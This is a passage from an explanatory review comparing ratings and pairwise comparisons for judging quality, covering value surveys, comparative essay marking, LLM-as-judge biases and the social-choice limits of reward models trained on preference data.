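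A side-by-side format can introduce its own errors. Broukhim and colleagues presented answers one after the other and found that people scored the second slightly higher. Comparing can also change what people pay attention to. *Moral preference reversals*, by Sager and others, reports six studies with 719 people about killing one person to save others. When people rated the acts separately, they judged killing someone directly to save many as worse than killing someone indirectly to save a few. When they considered the two acts together, the order reversed. One likely reason is that the number of lives saved is easier to evaluate next to another number. Neither format is obviously the distorted one, so a comparison can be free of scale errors and still measure something different from a rating.

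### Rankings and ratings of values

Researchers who study personal values have argued about the two formats for decades. Milton Rokeach asked people to rank the values within each of two lists of 18, because he thought ranking would force them to distinguish between values they regard similarly. Shalom Schwartz asked people to rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. McGraw Hill's *Self-Assessment*, a questionnaire in this style, uses a scale from −1 (opposed to one's principles) to 7 (of supreme importance).

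Schwartz used ratings and Rokeach used rankings, but they disagreed less than this difference suggests. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) wrote that people order values by importance relative to one another, and that trade-offs between values guide action. He criticised Rokeach's lists for being long and abstract and for omitting tradition and power. Researchers who use Schwartz-style ratings often subtract each person's average from all of that person's answers, so the analyst makes the comparison that Rokeach's respondents made themselves. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* recommends this subtraction as one of two corrections.

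*The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) analyzes the 1980 survey of parents, which compared the formats by giving people different forms at random. People who ranked the 13 qualities chose the three most desirable and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. People who rated them scored each quality separately on a five-point scale.

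Ratings and rankings put the values in nearly the same average order for the population as a whole, with a correlation of 0.966. Honesty came first and "acting like a child should" came last in both. But the differences between individual parents depended on the format. In the rankings, parents varied along a single dimension, from valuing self-direction, such as curiosity and good judgement, to valuing conformity, such as obedience and neatness. In the ratings, these were two separate dimensions that correlated at 0.68, so parents who put more weight on obedience also tended to put more weight on curiosity. *The Measurement of Values for Children* attributes this to how individuals use the scale, since someone who marks everything "extremely important" will score high on both.

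That is plausible, but ranking also forces some negative correlation between qualities, because moving one up pushes another down. With only two qualities, the correlation between their ranks would be −1 whatever people felt, while with 13 the correlations would average −1/12 if all the ranks vary equally. A ranking therefore can't show that a parent cares a great deal about both qualities.

The analysts tested which format measured individuals better by using parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion to predict where they stood between self-direction and conformity. These factors accounted for 44% of the variation in the rankings and 27% in the ratings. This favours ranking, although the result depends on how the analysts extracted a single contrast from two overlapping dimensions. The earlier studies reviewed in the report are more mixed. Rankings were slightly more consistent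 when people answered again later, but ratings were somewhat better at predicting other variables, and ranking took about three times as long.

Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, suspected that some people avoid hard choices by rating every quality as highly and equally desirable. They used data from 466 adults in the same survey. When they removed the people who barely distinguished between qualities, the results from ratings resembled those from rankings. They concluded that ranking may be the better method.

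Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) reached the opposite conclusion in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*. Each participant both ranked and rated 42 values, gave their attitudes on 30 controversial issues and judged the ethics of 74 behaviours. The researchers checked 36 expected links, including 18 between valuing honesty and condemning particular dishonest acts. Ratings predicted these links better overall. Their advantage appeared among people who gave many values the same rating or made a moderate number of distinctions between values.

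Those are much the same people whom Krosnick and Alwin blamed for the weakness of ratings. A habit of giving high scores could artificially link a person's values and attitudes, but it should have made ratings perform worse on the honesty questions, where people who prize honesty ought to find dishonest acts less acceptable. The study by Maio and colleagues is the better test of whether forcing people to make distinctions helps, because it compares the two formats within the same person. Removing people who give tied ratings shows that they cause the difference between the formats, but not that their ties are wrong. Ranking draws out a preference that someone couldn't be bothered to express, but when two values matter equally to someone, the order they give is arbitrary.

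### Seven tasks scored and compared

Survey questions about values have no correct answers, so they can't show directly which format produces more mistakes. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, a different group from the Shah and colleagues who analysed COACH, chose tasks that mostly do. They ran seven experiments with 100 Mechanical Turk workers each, assigning workers at random to give numbers or to choose the larger of two. To put the formats on an equal footing, they turned each scorer's numbers into choices by comparing consecutive answers, and counted a tie as half an error. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give revised figures:

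| Task | Errors when choosing | Errors when scoring | Median time, choosing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
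| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answer, so "errors" there means disagreements between workers.

People made fewer errors when choosing between two items than when scoring them in six of the seven tasks, so they probably don't choose by scoring both items and subtracting. If they did, scoring would never do worse, because two scores always imply a choice and contain extra information. But the advantage of choosing was large only for circles and piano notes, and it disappeared for taglines, the task most like judging prose. The revision also removed the 2014 version's most striking result, a 46% error rate for scored city distances. Choosing took less time, but this is partly an artefact, since workers who saw the same items in pairs could have had fewer answers to give.

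Fewer errors per judgement do not settle the matter, because a choice records only which item won. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format gives better estimates of all the items' qualities from the same number of judgements. They used Thurstone's model for choices, with noise σ, and assumed that a score equals the true quality plus noise of size τ. Their result, which concerns the worst-case error of the best possible method, has two parts:

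- comparing is better if U × σ² < τ²
- scoring is better if L × σ² > τ²

Comparing works better when its noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores. U and L depend on σ and on how much the items can differ in quality, but not on the number of items or judgements, so a small trial can inform a large project.

The two conditions leave a wide gap in which the theorem does not establish whether rating or comparing is better. In the 2014 version, U is 5/κ² and L is 0.0008κ, where κ = Φ(2B/σ) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ)) and B is the furthest an item can lie from the average. If B and σ are both 1, κ is about 0.022, U is about 10,000 and L is about 0.00002. Even in the most favourable case, where κ is ¼ and U is 80, the theorem guarantees that comparing does better only if a score is about nine times as noisy as a choice.

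Large-sample statistics give a more precise answer when there are many items of nearly equal quality and plenty of judgements spread evenly over all pairs. Comparing then works better than scoring if σ² is below about 1.27τ². If people compared by scoring each item independently and subtracting, σ² would be 2τ², and scoring would work better. By Thurstone's formula for σ², comparing works better once the correlation r between the two impressions exceeds about 0.36, so its advantage depends on how much error two items share when someone sees them together.

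Shah and colleagues also estimated the items' qualities from the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time, in the three tasks that allowed it. Choices put the items in a more accurate order than scores did in all three. For city distances, the order from choices had a correlation of 0.55 with the truth, compared with 0.09 for the order from scores. Choices also gave closer estimates of the actual values for distances and piano notes. Scores were very slightly closer for spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been almost equally noisy.

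### Marking essays by comparison

Schools and exam boards face this question in practice because some markers are harsher than others. In comparative judgement, teachers say which of two essays is better, and a Thurstone or Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into marks. Harsh and lenient teachers can contribute equally, and nobody needs a detailed marking scheme.

Comparing can require many judgements, since 100 essays form 4,950 possible pairs. Somebody therefore has to choose which pairs to use, and the choice affects accuracy. Shah and colleagues proved that if each item is compared only with its neighbours in a chain, the total squared error can grow at least as fast as the cube of the number of items, because errors accumulate along the chain. If comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the error grows with the square.

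To save effort, adaptive comparative judgement pairs essays that have done about equally well so far, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one provides little information. Early reports gave very high reliability, but simulations by Tom Bramley at Cambridge Assessment showed that adaptive pairing inflates the usual reliability figure. The figure could look respectable even when simulated judges chose at random.

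Reliability is usually measured as the share of the variation in estimated marks left after subtracting the estimated error. If the marks have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 1, the reliability is (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75. Suppose every judge decides by tossing a coin, and adaptive pairing matches essays with similar estimated marks. An essay that wins its first three contests by luck then faces opponents with high marks. It wins half of these contests, as the model predicts for a good essay facing other good ones, so it keeps its high mark. Against random opponents, winning half the time would have pulled its mark back to the middle. Adaptive pairing thus preserves differences that arose by luck, and the formula counts them as real differences in quality.

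Comparative judgement may still be reliable, but the evidence has to come from somewhere else, for example from two separate groups of judges who mark the same essays with separate pairings. If the groups' marks agree, lucky starts can't be the cause, because they would differ between the groups.

### When the judge is a language model

Developers now use language models for much of this judging, and the results are less favourable to comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. They started with pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or ingratiating, with instructions not to alter its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer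 in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The gap appeared with all four judges and all three styles.

A second test used prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges were told to consider only the formatting. When two answers followed the rules equally well, the judges gave them identical scores in 85–93% of cases, but chose the tie option in only 2–7% of comparisons.

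Thurstone's model suggests why. Suppose two answers both deserve a 5, and an assertive tone adds 0.2 to the judge's impression of one of them. A judge who reports whole points gives both a 5. A judge who has to choose can only go by the tone, and with σ at 0.2 picks the assertive answer 84% of the time. The closer two answers are on the criterion that matters, the more an irrelevant feature influences the choice. The sensitivity to small differences in quality that makes comparison attractive also makes it sensitive to small differences in tone.

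The low figure for scores could simply mean that they are insensitive to differences in quality, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its score. Another test by Tripathi and colleagues partly addresses this. They paired an answer that followed all the rules with an assertive one that broke at least one. The assertive tone made comparisons pick the correct answer much less often, especially when the other answer broke only one or two rules, but scores stayed about as accurate. For checkable rules, then, the scores were both steadier and more accurate. The MT-Bench result is harder to interpret, because those answers have no agreed quality and a confident rewrite may be a real improvement. A neutral rewrite by the same model would have helped separate the effect of style from that of rewriting.

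Models' comparisons can also contradict one another. In a smaller test with two Llama 3 models, Tripathi and colleagues found that in 8–11% of cases the models preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. When the models ranked three answers, replacing one of them reversed the order of the other two in 7–17% of cases. So a ranking, like a rating, can depend on what else is in the set.

The study used judges from 2024, which are well behind the models developers use now, and excluded OpenAI's GPT models. It also doesn't show that people are as easy to sway as these judges when they compare answers. People can also be swayed when they give scores. Broukhim and colleagues found that people scored longer answers higher, though length sometimes reflects useful content.

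### Choosing a format

People judge more steadily by comparing than by rating when they differ in severity, when their standards may shift during the work, and when they can recognise quality more easily than they can describe it. The two items should appear together, with their order varied across judges, and should differ mainly in what the designer wants to measure. This last condition is met almost perfectly when people compare circles by area, but not at all when they compare two equally correct answers written in different styles.

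Rating is steadier than comparing when the criterion is specific enough to check and many items may deserve the same score. Raters need a fixed reference, such as a concrete label, a benchmark or a calibration item that reappears at intervals. A bare scale from 1 to 10 provides none of these. Such a scale works worst when a teacher is rating a learner who is improving, because the range of behaviour the teacher sees changes with the learner.

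A designer can also combine rating and comparing by asking judges to compare every new behaviour with the same stored example. Judges still make comparisons, which people seem to do best, and the reference point no longer depends on the learner's earlier behaviour. But the example has to be close enough in quality to the new behaviour to be informative. Once the learner beats it every time, further comparisons provide almost no information, and the designer needs a better example and some comparisons that link it to the old one.

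Shah and colleagues recommend trying both ratings and comparisons on a few items whose true values are known, and measuring the noise in each. Known values are a better check than agreement between judges, because an assertive tone can sway every judge in the same direction.

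## What a comparison leaves out

A comparison between two answers records only which one won, so the result is the same whether the judge is harsh or lenient. But it doesn't show whether the winner was good or how much better it was. Once a developer pools choices from many people, the data also no longer show whose priorities decided the result.

### Whether either answer is acceptable

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a toddler. Two answers recommend an adult dose, and one adds that the parent should call a doctor if the fever lasts. A labeller who has to choose will pick the answer that mentions the doctor, and training will make the chatbot more likely to give it. The labeller would have recorded the same preference if both doses had been safe.

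A reward model trained on pairs can always pick a best answer, even if every answer is bad. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) studied this problem in systems that write N answers to a prompt and use a reward model to choose one. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. One likely reason is that each extra answer to a hard prompt is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad one.

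They propose giving labellers an outside option, which lets them reject all the answers. If rejecting everything has a score of 0, the probability that a labeller picks answer i is

P(i) = e^Rᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ e^Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ is the answer's score, the sum covers all the answers on offer, and the 1 stands for the outside option, since e⁰ = 1. In both rows below, answer A scores one point more than answer B:

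| Scores of A and B | Forced choice | Choice with an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | A 73%, B 27% | A 70.5%, B 26.0%, neither 3.5% |
| −1 and −2 | A 73%, B 27% | A 24.5%, B 9.0%, neither 66.5% |

Forced choices don't show whether a pair of answers is good or bad, but the outside option does. It also fixes the constant that the Bradley–Terry model leaves open, so a score above 0 means that labellers would usually accept the answer. Rho and Lee used this threshold to withhold answers that fell short, which cut false acceptances by 70% compared with always showing the top-scoring answer. They tested this on the sentiment of film reviews, where mistakes do little harm. A system that withholds answers also needs something else to offer, such as a human agent.

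Some developers have collected this information and then thrown it away. Rho and Lee point out that labellers for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark a pair "Neither response is valid", but its creators removed those pairs before training. Those pairs came from the prompts on which the chatbot most needs correction.

Removing only some of the rejections also biases the scores. Suppose labellers reject everything in 60% of cases, and a developer discards rejections until they make up 30% of the data. By Rho and Lee's formula for this bias, every score rises by ln(0.7/0.4) − ln(0.3/0.6), or about 1.25. An answer that should score −1 then scores about 0.25 and appears acceptable.

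A designer could instead ask labellers to mark each answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable". This takes more clicks but provides more information, because a labeller who picks A when "neither" is an option hasn't said whether B is also acceptable. A rating scale can also record acceptability if one of its points has a label such as "4: safe to follow as written".

All these methods still depend on a reference point, such as a threshold for acceptable answers. Rho and Lee let the threshold vary between prompts, because people tolerate small errors in a creative answer that they would reject in a factual one. The threshold may also rise as the chatbot improves, unless labellers apply a concrete label, such as "the dose suits the child's weight".

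### How much better the winner is

Suppose an update changes 1,000 of a chatbot's answers. It improves the wording of 980, which adds 0.2 points per answer, and introduces a dangerous error into the other 20, which subtracts 100 points per answer. People who compare the old and new answers will prefer the new one 98% of the time, even though the update gains 196 points and loses 2,000.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method can always avoid this kind of mistake if its data record only which answer won. Their proof needs only two chatbots that differ on two prompts. Suppose the first chatbot gives the better medical answer and the second writes the better letter. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other cares more about the letter. Their comparisons are identical,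 so a training method must choose the same chatbot for both developers, even though it is the wrong choice for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

The proof assumes that people always pick the answer they consider better, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes that they sometimes don't, and infers the strength of a preference from how often they disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if the model were true of people, enough repeated choices by people with the same values would reveal those values, up to an added constant.

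Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley–Terry model isn't true, because people can agree about trivial differences. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. If 99% of people agree on each pair, the model assigns both a gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. A serious question that splits people 60 to 40 gets a gap of only about 0.4. How often people agree shows how easily they can tell which answer is better, not how much the difference matters. Most datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, so the reward model has to estimate the frequency of agreement from similar pairs.

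### Asking people for a price

Whitfill and Slocum's solution was to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs, taken from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than only choosing the better answer. In one example, a labeller would pay 6.34 to replace the useless reply "#NAME?" with a proper list of data structures. In another, a labeller would pay 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

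Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, so that people who named large sums would not dominate. They then trained a language model to match the gap between two answers' scores to the price w, by minimising

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

On pairs held out of training, this method predicted prices with 55.92% lower squared error than DPO, which used only the choices. The prices therefore contain information that the choices lack and that the Bradley–Terry model fails to infer. But the methods were scored on how well they predicted prices, and only this one had trained on them, so the result doesn't show that prices measure what matters.

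A small experiment tested this more directly by asking labellers which of two chatbots they preferred overall. This was practical because the chatbots differed on only three prompts. Training on prices favoured the labeller's preferred chatbot in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

Whitfill and Slocum also ran a simulation in which an existing reward model supplied the true values. Training on the size of each gap earned 50% more reward than training on its direction alone, which indicates what strength is worth when someone can measure it perfectly. With real prices and a language model of 7 billion parameters, the gains were smaller:

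| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, giving more weight to pairs with higher prices | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Prices hardly changed how often the model was right. They shifted its successes towards the pairs that labellers cared about, but made it considerably worse on style. This is an improvement only if the prices are a good guide to importance, which there are several reasons to doubt.

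Money is worth different amounts to different people, so a rich labeller's ten dollars may reflect less concern than a poor labeller's two. Dividing each labeller's prices by their standard deviation corrects for this, but it also removes real differences in concern. A labeller who thinks most errors are grave ends up with the same spread of prices as one who thinks they hardly matter. The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a given person.

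Five labellers are enough to show that people can do the task, but too few to represent a chatbot's users. The labellers also never paid the prices they stated. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge this and cite research on hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. A stated price may also depend on the prices a labeller has just given, as a rating depends on the other items in the set.

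Even perfect prices would not set a zero point, the score above which an answer is acceptable. A labeller might pay a lot to replace an answer recommending a deadly dose with one recommending a merely harmful dose, though both are unacceptable. As with Bradley–Terry scores, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the differences between answers unchanged, so scores trained on prices still don't show whether an answer is acceptable.

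### Other signs of strength

Developers can also infer how strong a preference is from signs that labellers give without being asked. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a person takes to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Some labellers are generally slower than others, so the method compares times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those from one labeller. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the standard Bradley–Terry method while using 61–83% of the data.

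Knowing how strongly someone prefers one option helps because it lets us infer their other preferences. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, they presumably prefer B to C. But response time probably has the same weakness as agreement rates as a measure of strength, since people also spot a spelling mistake quickly, even if it matters little to them.

Choices can reveal the strength of a preference directly if the options involve chance, an approach that Whitfill and Slocum suggest for future work. Suppose someone has no preference between a mediocre answer for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of a good answer and a 1% chance of a dangerous one. On the usual theory of choice under risk, the mediocre answer's value to that person is 99% of the way from the dangerous answer's to the good one's. This single comparison shows how large one gap in value is relative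 to another, but the method requires people to judge small probabilities well.

A forced choice also hides why someone found it hard. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference from conflict. For example, a person may be indifferent about whether a runaway trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but conflicted about whether it hits their mother or 1,000 strangers. In both cases people may answer arbitrarily, and the data will then show a near-even split. In the paper's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

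Some values concern the pattern of decisions, so no single case can reveal them. Someone deciding who should get a donated kidney might choose the younger patient in every pair, yet object to a rule that never gives a kidney to anyone over 60. Flanigan and Si prove that choices about individual cases can leave some of these values completely undetectable.

### Whose values decide the result

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't in the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. The reward model receives the answers and the choices, but not the students' incomes.

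Suppose 80% of users are high-income, and the answers have the following values:

| Answer | Value to a high-income student | Value to a low-income student | Average value | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips only | 10 | 0 | 8 | 80% |
| Essay tips and a note on the grant | 9 | 50 | 17.2 | 20% |

Adding the note more than doubles the average value, but a reward model trained on pooled choices will score the answer with the note lower, because pooling choices between two answers amounts to a majority vote.

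Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, a Bradley–Terry reward model with enough data and flexibility ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The rule favours answers that few people rank low, and its result can depend on which other answers are in the pool.

For example, the pool might also include a dull government leaflet about the grant. Everyone prefers the tips with the note to the leaflet, but low-income students prefer the leaflet to the tips alone. The tips alone still win 80% of the time against either rival. The tips with the note win 20% of the time against the tips alone and 100% against the leaflet, an average of 60%. If the pool contains four nearly identical leaflets instead of one, that average rises to (20 + 4 × 100) / 5, or 84%, while the tips alone stay at 80%. The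 tips with the note now rank first, even though nobody's values have changed and the leaflet is nobody's favourite.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this matters for language models because the models often produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers that are close to others, though this requires a definition of "close".

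The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. The average for the tips with the note would fall from 84% to 20% if the high-income students claimed to prefer the leaflets. People can manipulate averaged ratings too, by exaggerating their scores.

Hidden context can also come from the criteria labellers use, even when their values don't differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on data in which some labellers had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. The conflict could be detected with a model that predicted a range of scores for each answer. Using the low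 end of that range as the score cut the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness.

### Adding up values across people

If people instead rate each answer and a model learns to predict the ratings by least squares, it learns each answer's average rating. In the grant example this would favour the note, provided that one point represents the same gain for everyone. People's zeros can differ, because if one student adds 10 to every rating, every answer's average rises by the same amount and the order stays the same. A rule that puts the worst-off first also needs a common zero, because applying it requires knowing who is worst off.

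Many economists doubt that any evidence could show that a point on one person's rating scale equals a point on another's. Giving everyone's ratings the same spread doesn't solve the problem. In the two-answer example, it would make a high-income student's gap of 1 equal to a low-income student's gap of 50, turning the average back into a majority vote. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the problem in their theory by aiming to satisfy only the developer, but they face it again when they combine prices from five people.

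Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons put answers in the right order by average value if people's disagreements follow the same well-behaved pattern for every answer. They also prove that no method can guarantee the right order in general, even with unlimited comparisons. The grant example doesn't meet the condition because students disagree far more about the note than about the essay tips.

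Gölz and colleagues calculated how much average value this can cost. They assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model and values every answer between 0 and 1. A number β measures how reliably people choose, and at β = 5 a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each person makes one comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which the best possible average is at least

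(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times what the method achieves. At β = 5 this is about 2.5. It is a worst case and doesn't describe a typical population. A guarantee for the population as a whole can also hide large losses for some of its members, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) looks for methods that protect chosen groups as well.

Halpern and colleagues point out that an even split between two answers can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population strongly disagree. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's values are a weighted sum of an answer's known features. If so, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average value, but reveals nothing about how unequally people benefit. Two comparisons from each person, or one that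 also records the strength of the preference, are enough to recover how values vary across the population. Developers who want to use this result must record which choices came from the same person.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce what the majority prefers. Suppose three equal groups rank a brief, a detailed and a humorous answer:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
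|---|---|---|---|
| One third | brief | detailed | humorous |
| One third | detailed | humorous | brief |
| One third | humorous | brief | detailed |

Suppose two thirds of people prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, two thirds prefer the detailed answer to a humorous one, and two thirds prefer the humorous answer to the brief one. Each person can have a consistent ranking even though the majority preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't match the majority on all three pairs, because the brief answer would have to score higher than itself. If each pair appears equally often in the training data, the Bradley–Terry model gives the three answers equal scores and predicts an even split for each pair.

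*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, barring ties, scores can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. Under the paper's model of random rankings, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But the cycle may involve only answers that nobody needs to choose. In one of the paper's examples, a majority prefers a fourth answer to each of the three in the cycle.

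When the best answers form a cycle, a chatbot can vary its answers. Nash learning from human feedback trains it to do at least as well as any rival in head-to-head comparisons. In the example, that means giving each answer a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues found that this method also achieves the smallest possible worst-case loss in average value.

Average ratings can't form a cycle, because numbers have an order. They resolve the cycle by using how strongly each group feels, which again requires that a point represent the same strength of feeling in every group.

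### People who rank their values

In surveys that ask people to rank their values, researchers lose the ability to compare how much different people care. Suppose three people rank three values, and each value gets 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. In each cell below, the first number is how much the person cares on a common scale from 0 to 10, and the second is the points:

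| Person | Honesty | Obedience | Curiosity | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 → 3 | 9 → 2 | 8 → 1 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 6 |
| Cleo | 5 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 9 → 3 | 6 |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each divide the same number of points among several values. Ana and Ben divide theirs identically, although Ana cares far more about every value. Cleo gives honesty fewer points than Ben does, although she cares about it more. Psychologists call scores with a fixed total ipsative. They show what matters most to Cleo, but not whether honesty matters more to her than to Ben.

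The fixed total also distorts the measured links between values and behaviour. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, a study of a forced-choice test, notes that the covariances between ipsative scores and any outside measure must sum to zero. If people who score high on honesty volunteer more, at least one other value must appear to go with volunteering less, even if people who care more about any of the three values volunteer more.

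Test designers accept these problems because forced choices make it harder to fake a good impression. A job applicant who would rate every virtue 10 can't rank them all first. To recover scores that can be compared between people, many designers now use Thurstone's model to estimate the traits behind the choices. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner tested this approach in simulations in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (2020). When every statement described a high level of some trait, the scores remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits.

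Choices between two such statements give information about the difference between a person's traits but little about their sum. A pair such as "I keep my promises" and "I give up easily" gives more information about the sum, because someone high on both honesty and persistence will choose the first and someone low on both will choose the second. But a job applicant can easily tell which answer an employer would prefer.

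## Reward models trained on scores and on comparisons

Like the designers of forced-choice tests, developers of reward models choose both what to ask people for and which loss to fit to the answers. Many studies change both at once, so a difference in their results could come from either. Developers can use either kind of answer with either kind of loss, because they can turn scores into pairs, as Ji and Chen did, or choices into single labels, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did for KTO.

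### Fitting scores or the gaps between them

Lee and colleagues isolate the choice of loss. They assume that a developer already has numerical scores for several answers to each prompt, and they compare two ways of training on them. Write rᵢⱼ for the score of answer j to prompt i, and fᵢⱼ for the score that the reward model predicts. Value regression picks the model that minimises the average, over all answers, of

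(fᵢⱼ − rᵢⱼ)²

Value-difference regression picks the model that minimises the average, over all pairs of answers to the same prompt, of

((fᵢⱼ − fᵢₖ) − (rᵢⱼ − rᵢₖ))²

Training a reward model to predict the gaps between scores for the same prompt uses the size of each gap as well as its direction, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss. A developer doesn't have to list every pair. They can instead subtract each prompt's average score from its scores and its average prediction from its predictions, then fit the predictions to the scores, which gives the same result.

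The analysis assumes that the true score of answer a to prompt x has two parts:

r(x,a) = f(x,a) + b(x)

The reward model can learn f, but it may be unable to learn the shift b, which is the same for every answer to a prompt. Such a shift could arise if a generous marker scored the answers to one prompt and a strict marker scored the answers to another.

Suppose a simple model scores maths explanations by their number of steps, and each extra step really is worth one point. One marker adds 7 to every score and another adds nothing.

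| Answer | Steps | Marker adds | Score | Prediction of value regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8.7 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7.6 |
| Prompt 2, answer C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Prompt 2, answer D | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4.3 |

The straight line that best fits the four scores is 9.8 − 1.1 × steps, so value regression gives the worse answer a higher value for both prompts. The slope is negative because the strict marker, who gave low scores, marked the answers with more steps. Within each prompt, the answer with one more step scored one point higher, so value-difference regression correctly estimates that a step is worth +1. More data with the same pattern would not correct value regression's error.

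The model makes this mistake only if it can't represent the shift. A model that could tell the prompts apart might learn to add 7 for one and 0 for the other, and would then rank the answers correctly. A language model reads the whole prompt, so it can learn shifts that depend on the prompt's content, but not shifts that depend on which marker received the prompt, unless it also learns who the marker was.

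### What the theorems guarantee

Lee and colleagues prove limits on how wrong the learned gaps between answers can be. For a finite list of candidate models, and leaving out most constants and a factor that grows slowly with the length of the list, the limits on the average squared error are:

| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Value regression | 2ε + (F² + FR)/Nₓ + σ²/N |
| Value-difference regression | F²/Nₓ + (σ² + FR)/N |

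Nₓ is the number of prompts, N is the total number of scored answers, and σ² is the noise in the scores. F is the largest score any candidate model can predict, and R is the largest score in the data. ε is the squared error the best candidate model would have even with unlimited data. For the straight line in the maths example, ε is about 1.2.

Differencing removes ε when the shift is its only cause. It also divides FR by the total number of answers instead of the number of prompts. With F = 5, R = 100 and ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, that term falls from 0.5 to 0.05. These are upper limits on the error, so a smaller one doesn't prove that the actual error is smaller. Lee and colleagues therefore also construct a problem in which value regression keeps choosing worse answers, while differencing almost certainly finds the best ones given enough prompts.

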